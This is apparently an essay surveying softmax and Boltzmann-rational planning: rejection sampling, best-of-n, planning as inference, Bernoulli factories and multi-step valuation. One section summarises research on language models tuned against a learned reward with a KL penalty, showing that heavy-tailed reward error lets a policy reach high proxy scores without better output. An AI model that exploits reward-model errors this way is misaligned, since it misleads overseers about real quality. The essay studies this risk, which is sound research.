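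If the planner tried to learn U* during the search by setting it to the highest utility seen so far, it would accept the first proposal with probability 1, because the first proposal is always the best so far. It would have to draw a batch of actions to estimate the maximum before accepting any, and even then it might set U* too low.

In practice, a planner may also limit the number of proposals. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes a version that draws a fixed number, returns one that passes the test, and returns the first proposal if none does. The paper treats this fallback as a random draw from the prior. But a proposal that has failed the test is, on average, somewhat worse than a fresh draw, so it would be better to return a fresh draw instead.

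### Utilities with no upper limit

If expected utility has no upper limit, no valid U* exists, though the softmax rule may still be well defined. Suppose utilities under the prior are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At alpha = 2, the utilities of softmax choices are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2. A planner can approximate this distribution by picking a finite U* and always accepting proposals with utility above it. With U* = 4, the planner samples roughly the top 2 per cent of the softmax distribution incorrectly and needs about 400 proposals on average to choose an action. Raising U* to 5 reduces that share to about 0.1 per cent but increases the average number of proposals to about 3,000.

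No such approximation works if the utilities are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, exp(t × x) multiplied by the chance of exceeding x grows without limit as x increases. When t equals alpha, Z is at least as large as this product for every x, so Z is infinite for every alpha above zero and the softmax probabilities do not exist.

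The free-energy objective has no maximum either. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed prior, an agent can reach any average utility, however high, at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It does this by moving a tiny amount of probability far out into the tail. For example, suppose the chance that utility exceeds x is 1/x² for x above 1, and the agent raises the chance of exceeding a million from one in a trillion to one in a hundred thousand. This adds at least 10 to average utility, a gain of at least a million times a probability of about 0.00001, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. By moving probability even further out, the agent can gain more utility with a smaller KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also show that when the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence does limit average utility.

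This matters most when the planner's utilities contain errors. Kwa and colleagues study language models trained to score well on a learned measure of quality, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The score is the true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying close to the original model and producing nothing better. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that accepts anything scoring above a threshold, which they offer as a possible model of satisficing. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted options falls back to that of a random choice, because the highest-scoring options have large errors and ordinary quality. So an agent with unreliable utilities can do worse by raising its threshold,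 even if search takes no effort. If the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, a similar theorem shows that average quality instead rises without limit as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably does not hold in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in existing scoring models. They used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, to score 16,000 short texts written by a language model. The scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the language model would produce it with a probability of only about exp(−1,340). A finite set of texts always has a highest score, so a valid U* exists, but a planner that accepted only this sequence would need about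 exp(1,340) proposals to find it once.

### Proposing better actions

The planner can also reduce the number of proposals by drawing from a better prior. At alpha = 5, the commuter whose habits put 80 per cent of Q on the back road needs 6.6 proposals on average, three times as many as with a uniform prior. If habit put 80 per cent on the train and 10 per cent on each of the other options, the average would be 1.2. But changing the prior also changes the choice probabilities.

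For a single decision with known utilities, the best prior puts all its probability on the best action. Choosing a prior is more useful when a planner has to use the same one in many different situations. The best prior is then the optimal prior from rational inattention. Genewein and colleagues point out that it minimises the average KL divergence between what the planner proposes and what it chooses. If the planner knows the maximum utility in each situation and sets U* to it, the prior that maximises the overall objective also minimises the average of log E[N].

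With a uniform prior at alpha = 5, the commuter who checks the traffic needs an average of 2.5 proposals. The optimal prior, which favours the train, lowers the average to 1.6. It also lowers average utility slightly, from 1.05 to 1.04, because the commuter more often fails to take the motorway when it is clear. Most of the reduction in proposals comes on jammed mornings, when the train is the right choice and usually the first proposal.

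Computing the optimal prior directly would defeat the purpose of sampling, because the standard algorithm repeatedly evaluates every action in every situation. Grau-Moya and Braun let the planner learn the prior from experience, making each accepted action slightly more likely to be proposed again. In a simulation with ten actions, five environments and utilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the prior approached the optimal one and the average number of proposals fell. Planners with a higher alpha took longer to learn and needed more proposals throughout. The simulation confirms that the learning rule works, but it is small enough to check every action easily, so it doesn't show how much computation a planner would save on a large problem. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018) applies the same idea with neural networks as the prior.

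Alpha also affects which prior the planner learns. In the simulation, planners with a high alpha spread their prior over all the actions that were best in some environment, while those with a low alpha concentrated it on a few actions that did fairly well in most environments. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the choice with a shop that recommends an item after each purchase. The ideal recommendation, such as a sleeve for someone who has just bought a laptop, is worth 3, the bestseller in the customer's category 2.2, and the bestseller in a broader group 1.6. A planner that can make only a few proposals has reason to keep to the bestsellers, since an item as specific as a laptop sleeve is useless to most customers.

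A learned prior is also risky, because it may rarely or never propose the best action once the planner's circumstances change. The commuter's optimal prior excludes the back road, so if roadworks closed every other route, the commuter would never consider the only one still open.

### Keeping the best option seen

Rejection sampling seems to waste scarce computation by discarding good proposals. A planner at alpha = 100 may evaluate and reject 198 policies, then accept one that is worse than several of them. It could instead draw a fixed number n of proposals and take the best. Developers of language models use this method, called best-of-n, when they have a model write n replies and keep the one that a reward model scores highest.

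In the million-policy problem, the best of n proposals falls short of the maximum by 2/(n + 2) on average. For n = 199 this shortfall is just under 0.010, compared with just over 0.010 for rejection sampling that uses the same number of proposals on average.

This is partly a coincidence of the example. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out exactly when best-of-n and the softmax rule give the same distribution, assuming that no two options tie. They do so only if, for some maximum utility b, the chance under the prior that an option is worth at most u is

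exp(alpha × (u − b) / (n − 1)) for every u up to b

In the million-policy problem this chance is the square root of u. When u is close to 1, the square root of u is almost the same as exp((u − 1)/2), which has the required form when n = 2 × alpha + 1. The two functions differ at lower values of u, but this hardly matters because both methods nearly always choose a policy with u close to 1.

The objection gets stronger for other spreads of utility. Suppose each policy has two independent parts, each part's loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit of utility, and the planner draws both parts together. To bring the average total loss down to 0.1, rejection sampling needs alpha = 20 and 400 proposals, while best-of-n needs fewer than 160. With ten parts, rejection sampling needs more than 4,000 times as many proposals as best-of-n for the same small loss.

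The formula for log E[N] explains the gap. At high alpha, each part adds about 1 to the term alpha × (U* − average utility), so every extra part multiplies the cost of rejection sampling by a further factor of about e, on top of exp(KL). Best-of-n avoids most of this. The KL divergence of its choices from the prior is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n is never more than e times exp(KL). (This formula assumes a large set of options. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is accurate when n is small compared with the number of options and far too high when n is large.)

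Results on long replies from language models support the same conclusion. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) treats a reply as a series of independent tokens (words or pieces of words) whose rewards add up. As replies get longer and n grows exponentially with their length, best-of-n comes close to the softmax rule. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to tokens that depend on the ones before them. The divergence per token shrinks to zero, so the total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the length. In these models best-of-n needs about exp(KL) replies. Exact rejection sampling with U* at the maximum must also make up for the shortfall, which grows in proportion to length, so it needs more replies than best-of-n by a factor that grows exponentially with length.

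Rejection sampling beats best-of-n in some cases. The best of two random routes gives the commuter an average utility of 0.84, and the best of three gives 0.92. At alpha = 5, rejection sampling gives 0.94 with only 2.2 proposals. Knowing that no route has a utility above 1.0 helps a lot when the best action is common, because the commuter can stop as soon as the train comes up, whereas best-of-n keeps drawing.

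Apart from average utility, another reason to use rejection sampling is that it reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly, whatever the spread of utilities. Among all distributions with the same KL divergence from the prior, the softmax distribution has the highest average utility. This matters if the prior contains knowledge that the utilities leave out, because staying close to the prior then has some value of its own. In an example plotted in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n gets noticeably less reward than the maximum possible at the same divergence until n reaches about 50.

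That paper also offers a compromise in which the planner draws n proposals and picks one of them by the softmax rule, instead of always taking the best. Its choices approach the exact softmax distribution as n grows, with a KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The planner compares the proposals only with one another, so it avoids the hardest practical problem of rejection sampling, the need for U*. An agent that can accept a small error therefore has little reason to use the exact method.

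Another defence of rejection sampling is that it uses slightly less memory than best-of-n. It needs no memory of earlier proposals because the planner judges each one by itself, but best-of-n only requires the planner to remember the best action so far and its utility.

Parallel search is a bigger advantage. Ortega and colleagues point out that a planner can test many proposals at once and return any that passes, without comparing results across processors. The planner must pick among the accepted proposals without regard to their utility. If good actions take longer to evaluate, it should not take the first to finish, since that would favour worse ones. It also needs spare processors. With 200 processors at alpha = 100, the chance that at least one proposal passes is only 63 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance takes about 915. Best-of-n also runs in parallel and always returns an action,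 but it has to wait for every processor and compare the results.

All these comparisons count proposals, and that number depends on the prior and the aspiration level as well as on alpha. They leave out the time and memory that each proposal takes. Evaluating a proposal may take only a glance at a timetable if it is a route, or a long search if it is a chess move. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between their measure of cost and the time and memory complexity studied in computer science "is not known".

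## Planning when outcomes are uncertain and must be simulated

The planner described so far can compute the expected utility of any action it proposes. Many planners cannot, and may have only a simulator, a program that takes an action and returns one possible outcome, drawn with the correct probability. For example, a commuter with a traffic simulator can generate a clear morning or a jammed one but may have no formula for how often each occurs. Such a planner must still choose actions by their average utility, though each simulation gives it only one outcome.

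### Planning as inference

Statistical inference usually works backwards from known facts to their probable causes. Planning as inference uses the same methods to choose an action, by assuming that the goal has been reached and inferring which action probably led to it. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) describes this as updating beliefs about an agent's actions based on future goals instead of past facts. This approach is attractive because existing inference software can then do the planning.

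The simplest such program has three steps:

1. Draw an action a from Q.
2. Simulate one outcome o of that action.
3. Give the run the weight exp(alpha × u(o)).

The program does this many times, picks one run with probability proportional to its weight, and takes the action from that run. If every action has only one possible outcome, the result is the softmax rule. Otherwise an action's probability depends on the average weight of its runs:

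P(a) is proportional to Q(a) × average of exp(alpha × u(o))

The softmax rule weights each action by exp(alpha × average of u(o)). A program that instead averages exp(alpha × u(o)) over the possible outcomes gives an action a larger weight whenever its utility varies, because the exponential function curves upwards. The program therefore favours gambles.

Suppose one action gives a guaranteed utility of 0.5 and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so with a uniform prior the softmax rule chooses each half the time. A program that weights each simulated run by exp(alpha × utility) favours the gamble. At alpha = 4, every run of the sure action has a weight of exp(2), or 7.4. Half the gamble's runs have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of exp(4), or 54.6, for an average of 27.8. The program therefore chooses the gamble 79 per cent of the time,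 as softmax would if the gamble's expected utility were 0.83. The gamble pays off in 98 per cent of the gamble runs that the program selects. But the agent can carry over only the action from the selected run, so when it acts, the gamble still pays off half the time.

For the commuter, the same bias lowers average utility from 0.94 to 0.88 at alpha = 5. The program takes the motorway 58 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under the softmax rule, because a clear morning on the motorway is worth 1.2. At alpha = 20, the program takes the motorway 96 per cent of the time and average utility falls to 0.81. Raising alpha never lowers average utility under the softmax rule, but it can in this program when outcomes are uncertain.

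### Why condition with a Boltzmann factor

Tolpin and Dobkin ask why planners use an exponential weight, or Boltzmann factor, when a rational agent would maximise expected utility. A common answer is that the factor models human error. Some researchers avoid the factor by conditioning directly on the goal, which means keeping only the runs in which the agent reaches it, but Tolpin and Dobkin argue that this is a mistake.

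In one example, Alice wants to meet Bob, who has left his phone at home. Bob goes to the first of two bars 55 per cent of the time, and Alice has the same habits. A program that simulates both choices and keeps only the runs in which they meet picks the first bar for Alice with probability 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60 per cent. But if Alice cares only about meeting Bob, she should always go to the first bar. The program is wrong because it treats Bob's choice as something Alice already knows.

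The error is even clearer if Alice wants to avoid Bob and likes both bars equally. Conditioning on success sends her to the second bar 55 per cent of the time, and she avoids Bob in every run the program keeps. In reality she would avoid him on only 50.5 per cent of evenings, compared with 55 per cent if she always went to the second bar.

Tolpin and Dobkin replace ordinary conditioning with stochastic conditioning, which averages the log probabilities of the possible facts and exponentiates the result. They also state preferences as probabilities. Suppose that Alice would join Bob with probability 0.9 if she knew where he was going and otherwise liked both bars equally. Meeting him then has a utility of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and she follows the softmax rule with alpha = 1 and her habits as the prior. If the probability of joining him rises to 0.999, she goes to the first bar 71 per cent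 of the time, and this share approaches 100 per cent as the probability approaches 1. When the model instead uses ordinary conditioning on a meeting, she goes to the first bar at most 60 per cent of the time.

Tolpin and Dobkin conclude that the Boltzmann factor is an indirect way to encode preferences that are themselves probabilistic. On their view, someone who eats eggs on some mornings and porridge on others is getting what he wants, and neither breakfast is a mistake. I don't think the example supports so strong a conclusion. Eggs may be worth less after a week of eggs, and an agent that maximises a utility reflecting this will vary its breakfast without choosing at random. The formal result does not depend on that argument. Stochastic conditioning averages over unknown facts inside the exponential, as the softmax rule does.

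### Keeping the chances fixed

The same bias appears in control as inference, which applies planning as inference to sequences of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) attaches to each step an event called optimality, with probability exp(reward), and asks which actions are likely given that every step is optimal. Since exp(reward) is a valid probability only when the reward is zero or less, a designer may first have to subtract the largest possible reward, as the rejection-sampling planner subtracts U*. When outcomes are random, exact inference in this model computes the value of an uncertain future as the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so one very good outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones.

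Levine traces the problem to the fact that conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the outcomes as well as those of the actions. In the earlier example it raises the gamble's chance of paying off from 50 to 98 per cent. The agent plans as if it could influence its own luck, at a price that depends on how far it departs from the true chances. Levine's correction holds the outcome probabilities at their true values and lets only the action probabilities change. The agent then looks for the distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the one that conditioning would give. For a single decision, this divergence is

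KL(P from Q) − alpha × average utility + a constant

Apart from the constant, this is the free-energy objective multiplied by −alpha, so minimising it gives the softmax rule with expected utility in the exponent.

Much of the later literature accepts this correction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) states the required assumption as a belief that the agent can affect what happens only through its actions. Without this assumption, approximate inference is not enough to remove the optimism. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that if the approximation has separate factors for transition probabilities and states, the transition probabilities still shift towards high-value states unless they are held fixed. Another correction,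 described in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), adds an entropy term that turns the objective back into expected reward.

Other researchers analyse the attitude to risk or make use of it. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) calls control as inference inherently risk-seeking. In its algorithm, alpha rises as the average cost falls, so the agent takes more risks as it gets better at the task. The paper also discusses how optimism can help an agent explore. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) points out that the uncorrected calculation is similar but not identical to conventional risk-seeking control, and uses a broader family of divergences to study risk. A taste for risk may suit some purposes, but in expected utility theory the utilities already express the agent's attitude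 to risk. A planner that prefers an even gamble between utilities of 0 and 1 to a sure utility of 0.5 has therefore miscalculated, because both options have the same expected utility.

Levine's correction defines the right probabilities but doesn't provide a way to sample from them using single simulated outcomes. His practical algorithms learn a policy or estimates of its value over many runs. A planner that proposes an action, tests it and moves on needs a different method.

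### Averaging several outcomes

One improvement is to simulate n outcomes of each proposed action and weight the run by exp(alpha × their mean utility). At alpha = 4, the program then takes the even gamble 55 per cent of the time with n = 10 and 50.5 per cent of the time with n = 100.

No finite n removes the bias. The mean of n outcomes still varies from run to run, and the exponential still rewards the lucky runs. When n is large, the gamble's log-odds against a sure action of the same expected utility are about

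alpha² × (variance of the gamble's utility) / (2n)

Doubling alpha therefore requires about four times as many simulations per proposal to keep the bias the same. A small bias is harmless for many purposes, so a planner with a simulator that needs little compute could use this method without refining it.

### A random number of outcomes

Jessica Taylor (jessicat on LessWrong) gave an exact remedy in a comment on Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a post about another subject. The planner draws a number n from a Poisson distribution, simulates n outcomes, and weights the run by the product of their utilities, none of which may be negative. If n is 0, the weight is 1.

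Multiplication avoids the bias because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Over many runs with the same n, the average weight of an action is EU(a) to the power n, however widely its utility varies. It remains to mix these powers in the right proportions. A Poisson distribution with mean alpha gives n the probability exp(−alpha) × alpha^n / n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The overall average weight is then

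exp(−alpha) × sum over n of (alpha × EU(a))^n / n! = exp(−alpha × (1 − EU(a)))

because the sum is the standard power series for exp(alpha × EU(a)). The constant exp(−alpha) is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves the softmax rule. Taylor's version used a mean of 1, which corresponds to alpha = 1.

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the planner can do the same by rejection sampling:

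1. Draw an action a from Q.
2. Draw n from a Poisson distribution with mean alpha.
3. Simulate n independent outcomes of a. For each, flip a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the outcome's utility.
4. If all n coins come up heads, take action a. Otherwise return to step 1 and draw everything afresh.

Averaged over outcomes, each coin comes up heads with probability EU(a), so the planner accepts a with probability exp(−alpha × (1 − EU(a))). *Optimal linear Bernoulli factories for small mean problems* (2015) uses a property of Poisson distributions that gives a shorter proof. If the number of flips is Poisson with mean alpha and each flip lands tails with probability 1 − EU(a), the number of tails is also Poisson, with mean alpha × (1 − EU(a)). The planner accepts a when there are no tails, and a Poisson variable is zero with probability exp(−mean).

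The coin flips also show why the planner treats a gamble like a sure payoff with the same expected utility. A sure utility of 0.5 produces heads half the time, and an even gamble on 0 or 1 produces a certain head half the time and a certain tail otherwise, so the results are indistinguishable. At alpha = 4, the planner therefore accepts either action with probability exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent.

When n is 0, the planner accepts an action without simulating it, and the method needs these acceptances. At alpha = 4, n is 0 for about 2 per cent of proposals, and those make up 13.5 per cent of the acceptances when every action has an expected utility of 0.5. The simulated outcomes in an accepted run are a poor forecast, because every simulated gamble in it was won. A loss has a utility of 0, which always produces tails and so rejects the action. The method corrects only the choice of action, and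 the planner must simulate the chosen action again to predict its result.

### The cost of simulation

The planner can stop at the first tail, which saves many simulations. It reaches the k-th simulation only if n is at least k and the first k − 1 coins came up heads. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of simulations for each proposal of a:

(1 − exp(−alpha × (1 − EU(a)))) / (1 − EU(a))

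For an expected utility of 0.5 at alpha = 4, this number is 1.7, compared with 4 if the planner completes every batch. The number approaches alpha as expected utility approaches 1, so the planner spends most of its effort on good actions and quickly discards bad ones.

The number of proposals is a bigger problem. The planner uses the basic sampler's acceptance probability with U* fixed at 1, the highest utility an outcome can have. If the best action's expected utility is below 1, the planner rejects even that action most of the time. The table shows the effect at alpha = 20.

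| Best expected utility | Increase in proposals over the best U* | Simulations per proposal of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.7 times | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 55 times | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 times | 2.0 |

Rescaling helps only if no outcome reaches the top of the scale. If the best possible outcome has utility 0.6, the planner can divide every utility by 0.6 and multiply alpha by 0.6, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and lowers U* to 0.6. But if the best action is a gamble that sometimes yields utility 1, U* has to stay at 1. The method therefore works best when alpha is moderate or when some action nearly always succeeds.

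The commuter's utilities run from 0.2 to 1.2, so the planner subtracts 0.2 from each. At alpha = 5, it then needs 5.9 proposals on average, compared with 2.2 when it can compute expected utilities and set U* to 1.0. It simulates about 12 mornings per decision. Only four different outcomes are possible across the three routes, so listing them would be much quicker.

### Bernoulli factories

The acceptance step is an example of a Bernoulli factory, a procedure that uses flips of a coin with unknown probability p of heads to simulate a coin with probability f(p) of heads. For instance, a factory for p² flips the coin twice and reports heads only if both flips land heads. Keane and O'Brien posed the general problem in 1994. *The Fundamental Theorem of Perfect Simulation* (2017) describes a factory for exp(−p), which researchers needed to simulate diffusions, a type of continuous random path,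 without approximation. *Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales* (2009) gives an alternative to the Poisson method, obtaining exp(−a × p), for a below 1, from a power series with alternating signs.

Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, use the Poisson factory to choose among m actions by the softmax rule, using only samples. Their basic procedure is the one above with a uniform prior. They bound the number of samples it needs by alpha × m × exp(alpha × (1 − best expected utility)).

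Their work also suggests a reason to prefer softmax to maximisation when outcomes must be simulated. A procedure that uses finitely many samples cannot reproduce a function that jumps. The choice of the best action jumps when another action overtakes it in expected utility, so no such procedure can always find the best action. Softmax probabilities change smoothly, and the planner can reproduce them exactly.

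Dughmi and colleagues need exactness because they design mechanisms, which are rules that allocate things according to the preferences people report. Suppose a person values three objects at 1, 2 and 3. One urn contains only the object worth 2, and the other contains the objects worth 1 and 3, with the one worth 1 slightly more common, so its average is just under 2. A mechanism that estimates each urn's average from samples will sometimes assign her the second urn by mistake. She can prevent this by claiming that the best object is worth 0, so she has a reason to lie. An exact softmax choice combined with suitable payments removes that reason. A planner acting for itself doesn't rely on other people's reports, so it can usually tolerate a small error.

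The planner can also avoid the exponential running time by first estimating the best expected utility to within about 1/alpha, then adding the gap between this estimate and 1 to every action's probability of heads. The best action then produces heads nearly every time. Adding the same amount to every action doesn't change the softmax choice probabilities, so an error in the estimate affects only the running time.

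Adding probabilities is difficult because it relies on a factory that doubles p, and the factory's running time grows without bound as the result approaches 1. Dughmi and colleagues therefore scale all the probabilities down slightly and raise alpha to compensate.

The number of samples then grows in proportion to alpha⁴ × m² × log(alpha × m). With two actions, a best expected utility of 0.5 and alpha = 20, this is about 2.4 million, before multiplying by a constant factor well above one. The bound for the basic procedure is about 880,000, so the faster version improves on it only at larger alpha. The faster version must also sample every action to estimate the best one, so it loses the main advantage of rejection sampling in problems with a million policies. A planner that already knows an upper limit on expected utility could skip the estimate and add a fixed amount instead.

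### Other ways to handle uncertain outcomes

For each proposed action, the planner can run an inner calculation that goes through all the outcomes and returns the expected utility. *Inference about inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic programs, explains how one such program can contain another. The inner calculation gives exact softmax choices and allows U* to be as low as the best expected utility. The amount of computation depends on the number of outcomes. If an outcome depends on 20 independent yes-or-no facts, the planner must evaluate about a million combinations for every proposed action, while the number of combinations makes no difference to the Poisson method. Replacing the inner calculation with a random sample of outcomes brings back the bias towards gambles.

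*Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning* (2020) tries to avoid the inner calculation in another way. It states the problem as stochastic conditioning and applies inference algorithms designed to work with random subsets of large data sets.

A planner could also keep the coin flips but fix n instead of drawing it at random. It then accepts an action with probability EU(a)^n, so

P(a) is proportional to Q(a) × EU(a)^n

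This power rule has no bias towards gambles, because it depends only on expected utility. The commuter who weights each route by the square of its expected utility follows the rule with n = 2. The odds depend on the ratio of expected utilities, whereas the softmax rule's odds depend on the difference. With n = 4, the odds are 16 to 1 for an action worth 1.0 over one worth 0.5, and also for an action worth 0.1 over one worth 0.05. With alpha = 4, the softmax rule gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for the first pair and 1.2 to 1 for the second. Adding the same amount to every utility changes the power rule's choices, so it suits only utilities with a natural zero. The two rules nearly agree when all the serious options have expected utilities close to 1. The power rule is slower when the options are poor. At n = 20, the planner accepts an action worth 0.5 about once in a million proposals, compared with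 once in 22,000 for the Poisson method at alpha = 20.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed weighting each run by a sigmoid of its utility, 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which is always between 0 and 1 and so needs no limit on utility. The participant claimed that this treats actions with equal expected utility alike, but Taylor correctly replied that its choice probabilities can't be written as a function of expected utility. The sigmoid curves upwards below zero and downwards above it, so with a uniform prior the program chooses an even gamble on −4 or 0 over a sure −2 about 68 per cent of the time, but an even gamble on 0 or 4 over a sure 2 only about 46 per cent. The sigmoid also gives a utility of 1,000 hardly more weight than a utility of 10.

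*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses a sigmoid in a model of exploration where uncertainty is meant to affect how far ahead an agent plans. With exponential weights and normally distributed changes and rewards, the environment's volatility would add only a constant that cancels, leaving the planning horizon unchanged.

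## Decisions that take several steps

In a single decision, an action's expected utility depends only on the world. If the action leads to another choice, its expected utility also depends on what the agent will choose then, and a softmax agent does not always choose the best action. "Softmax over expected utility" therefore leaves open how the agent should value its later choices.

### Four planners

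Suppose an agent with alpha = 2 can stop for a utility of 0.5 or continue to a choice between 1 and 0. If it continues, it applies the softmax rule again and takes the 1 with probability 0.88. To apply the rule at the first step, it must put a number on continuing. Four planners do this in different ways:

- The confident planner expects its later self to maximise.
- The realistic planner expects its later self to err by the same softmax rule.
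- The soft Bellman planner uses the log-sum-exp formula, which is Pitis's value of a menu.
- The KL-cost planner subtracts a charge at each step for departing from a uniform prior.

| Planner | Value of a later choice | Value of continuing | Probability of continuing | Average utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | largest EU | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Realistic | average EU under softmax | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
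| Soft Bellman | (1/alpha) × log of the sum of exp(alpha × EU) | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| KL-cost | (1/alpha) × log of the mean of exp(alpha × EU) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The soft Bellman planner adds an entropy bonus of 0.18 to the average utility of 0.88, so it values continuing at 1.06, which is more than the best outcome continuing can lead to. The KL-cost planner subtracts 0.16 from the same average and values continuing at 0.72.

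Only the realistic planner forecasts its utility correctly, but two of the others obtain more utility because they overrate the later choice, which happens to push them towards the better action. If stopping yielded 0.95, continuing would be worse on average, and the KL-cost planner would do best because it would continue least often.

As in a single decision, the right valuation depends on why the agent chooses at random. The soft Bellman planner suits an agent whose tastes vary, and the KL-cost planner suits one for which deliberation takes effort. The realistic forecast suits an agent that makes mistakes. The confident planner suits an agent whose later choices will be much more careful than its present one.

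### Softmax over whole plans

An agent could also avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan at the start. The example has three plans: stop, continue and take the 1, and continue and take the 0. At alpha = 2 their weights are exp(1), exp(2) and exp(0), or 2.7, 7.4 and 1. The two plans that continue have 76 per cent of the total weight, so the agent continues with the same probability as the soft Bellman planner.

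In any tree without chance or discounting, softmax gives each plan the same probability whether the agent chooses a whole plan at once or one step at a time. When the agent chooses among whole plans, each plan has weight exp(alpha × utility), and an action's total weight is the sum over the plans that begin with it. When the agent chooses one step at a time, the log-sum-exp formula sets the action's value to the logarithm of this sum divided by alpha. The softmax rule then multiplies that value by alpha and exponentiates it, which recovers the sum exactly.

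The result depends on what counts as a plan. In game theory, a complete strategy also specifies what the agent would do at choices it never reaches. If plans are complete strategies, stopping appears twice, once with each intended later choice, so its weight doubles. The probability of continuing then falls to 0.61, the same as for the KL-cost planner. The soft Bellman planner behaves like a KL-cost planner with a different prior, one that weights each action in proportion to the number of paths that follow it.

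Planning in advance and choosing on arrival give different probabilities when the agent might not reach a later choice. Suppose alpha is 2 and the agent reaches the choice between 1 and 0 only one time in ten. If it plans in advance, that choice changes expected utility by only 0.1, so it plans to take the 1 with probability 0.55. If it waits until it arrives, it takes the 1 with probability 0.88. Committing to a whole plan therefore multiplies alpha at each later choice by the probability of reaching that choice.

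### Liking or disliking later choices

The soft Bellman planner favours actions that lead to more options, even if the extra options are no better. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) adds a parameter, kappa, that controls this preference. In the notation used here, the modified model subtracts kappa × log(n)/alpha from the log-sum-exp value of a menu with n options. Setting kappa to 0 gives the soft Bellman planner, and setting it to 1 gives the KL-cost planner.

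Their example is a student who can start work now, which leads to one job, or go to college and then choose between two. If college and work are equally pleasant and all three jobs are equally good, the odds of going to college are 2^(discount × (1 − kappa)), where the discount is the weight on utility one period later. With a discount of 0.9, the soft Bellman student goes to college 65 per cent of the time and the KL-cost student 50 per cent. Alpha does not appear in the formula, so making the soft Bellman student more rational does not remove the preference for college.

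The parameter also determines when an agent wants an option removed. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that an agent wants an option added to a menu of m options only if it would choose that option with probability above 1 − (m/(m + 1))^kappa. In the earlier example, the agent would choose the 0 with probability 0.12, so any agent with kappa above about 0.18 would prefer to continue to the 1 alone. The KL-cost planner, for instance, would continue with probability 0.73 if the 0 were removed.

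Kappa also affects when the agent wants to choose. Suppose the outcome arrives on a fixed date and the agent may choose it now or later. With kappa = 0, the agent wants to choose now, because the bonus for choosing then arrives sooner and is discounted less. With kappa of 1 or more, choosing carries a penalty, so the agent postpones it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that many economists find it intuitive to want both larger menus and later choices. The soft Bellman planner cannot want both in this model.

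Discounting also makes choices about distant outcomes noisier, even when the agent discounts without bias. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period and alpha = 2, an agent choosing between immediate outcomes with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one with probability 0.88. If both outcomes are 20 periods away, the probability falls to 0.56.

Over many steps, the bonus for options can outweigh the utilities. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, by Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, describes a chain of ten states where the agent can leave or move on. Leaving pays 0.9 in the first state, 0.8 in the second and so on down to 0 in the tenth, and moving on from the tenth pays 0.5. The agent should leave at once. But at alpha = 1 the soft Bellman value of moving on from the first state is 2.74, so the soft Bellman planner moves on 86 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent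 for the confident planner and 45 per cent for the KL-cost planner. The soft Bellman planner prefers leaving only when alpha exceeds about 7.2.

The bonus can still help an agent search. If the last reward in the chain is 1 instead of 0.5, moving on is best, but a standard search method soon settles on the 0.9 and may take an astronomical number of trials to find the 1. A search with the entropy bonus finds it quickly. Painter and colleagues therefore propose a planner, Boltzmann Tree Search, that explores a simulated tree mostly by sampling actions with the softmax rule but values each state by its best action, as the confident planner does. When the search ends, it recommends the action with the highest estimated value. They prove that this recommendation converges to the best action for any alpha above zero.

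### Forecasts that make themselves true

The realistic planner's forecast of its own choices may not be unique, although this planner seems the natural choice for an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose an agent with alpha = 1 can either quit for 0 or work for 0.2 and then face the same choice again, with a discount factor of 0.98. If it expects to quit 37 per cent of the time at every later choice, working is worth 0.52, and at that value it quits 37 per cent of the time. If it expects almost never to quit, working is worth nearly 10, and it almost never quits. Both forecasts are correct, and the softmax rule does not determine which one the agent should hold.

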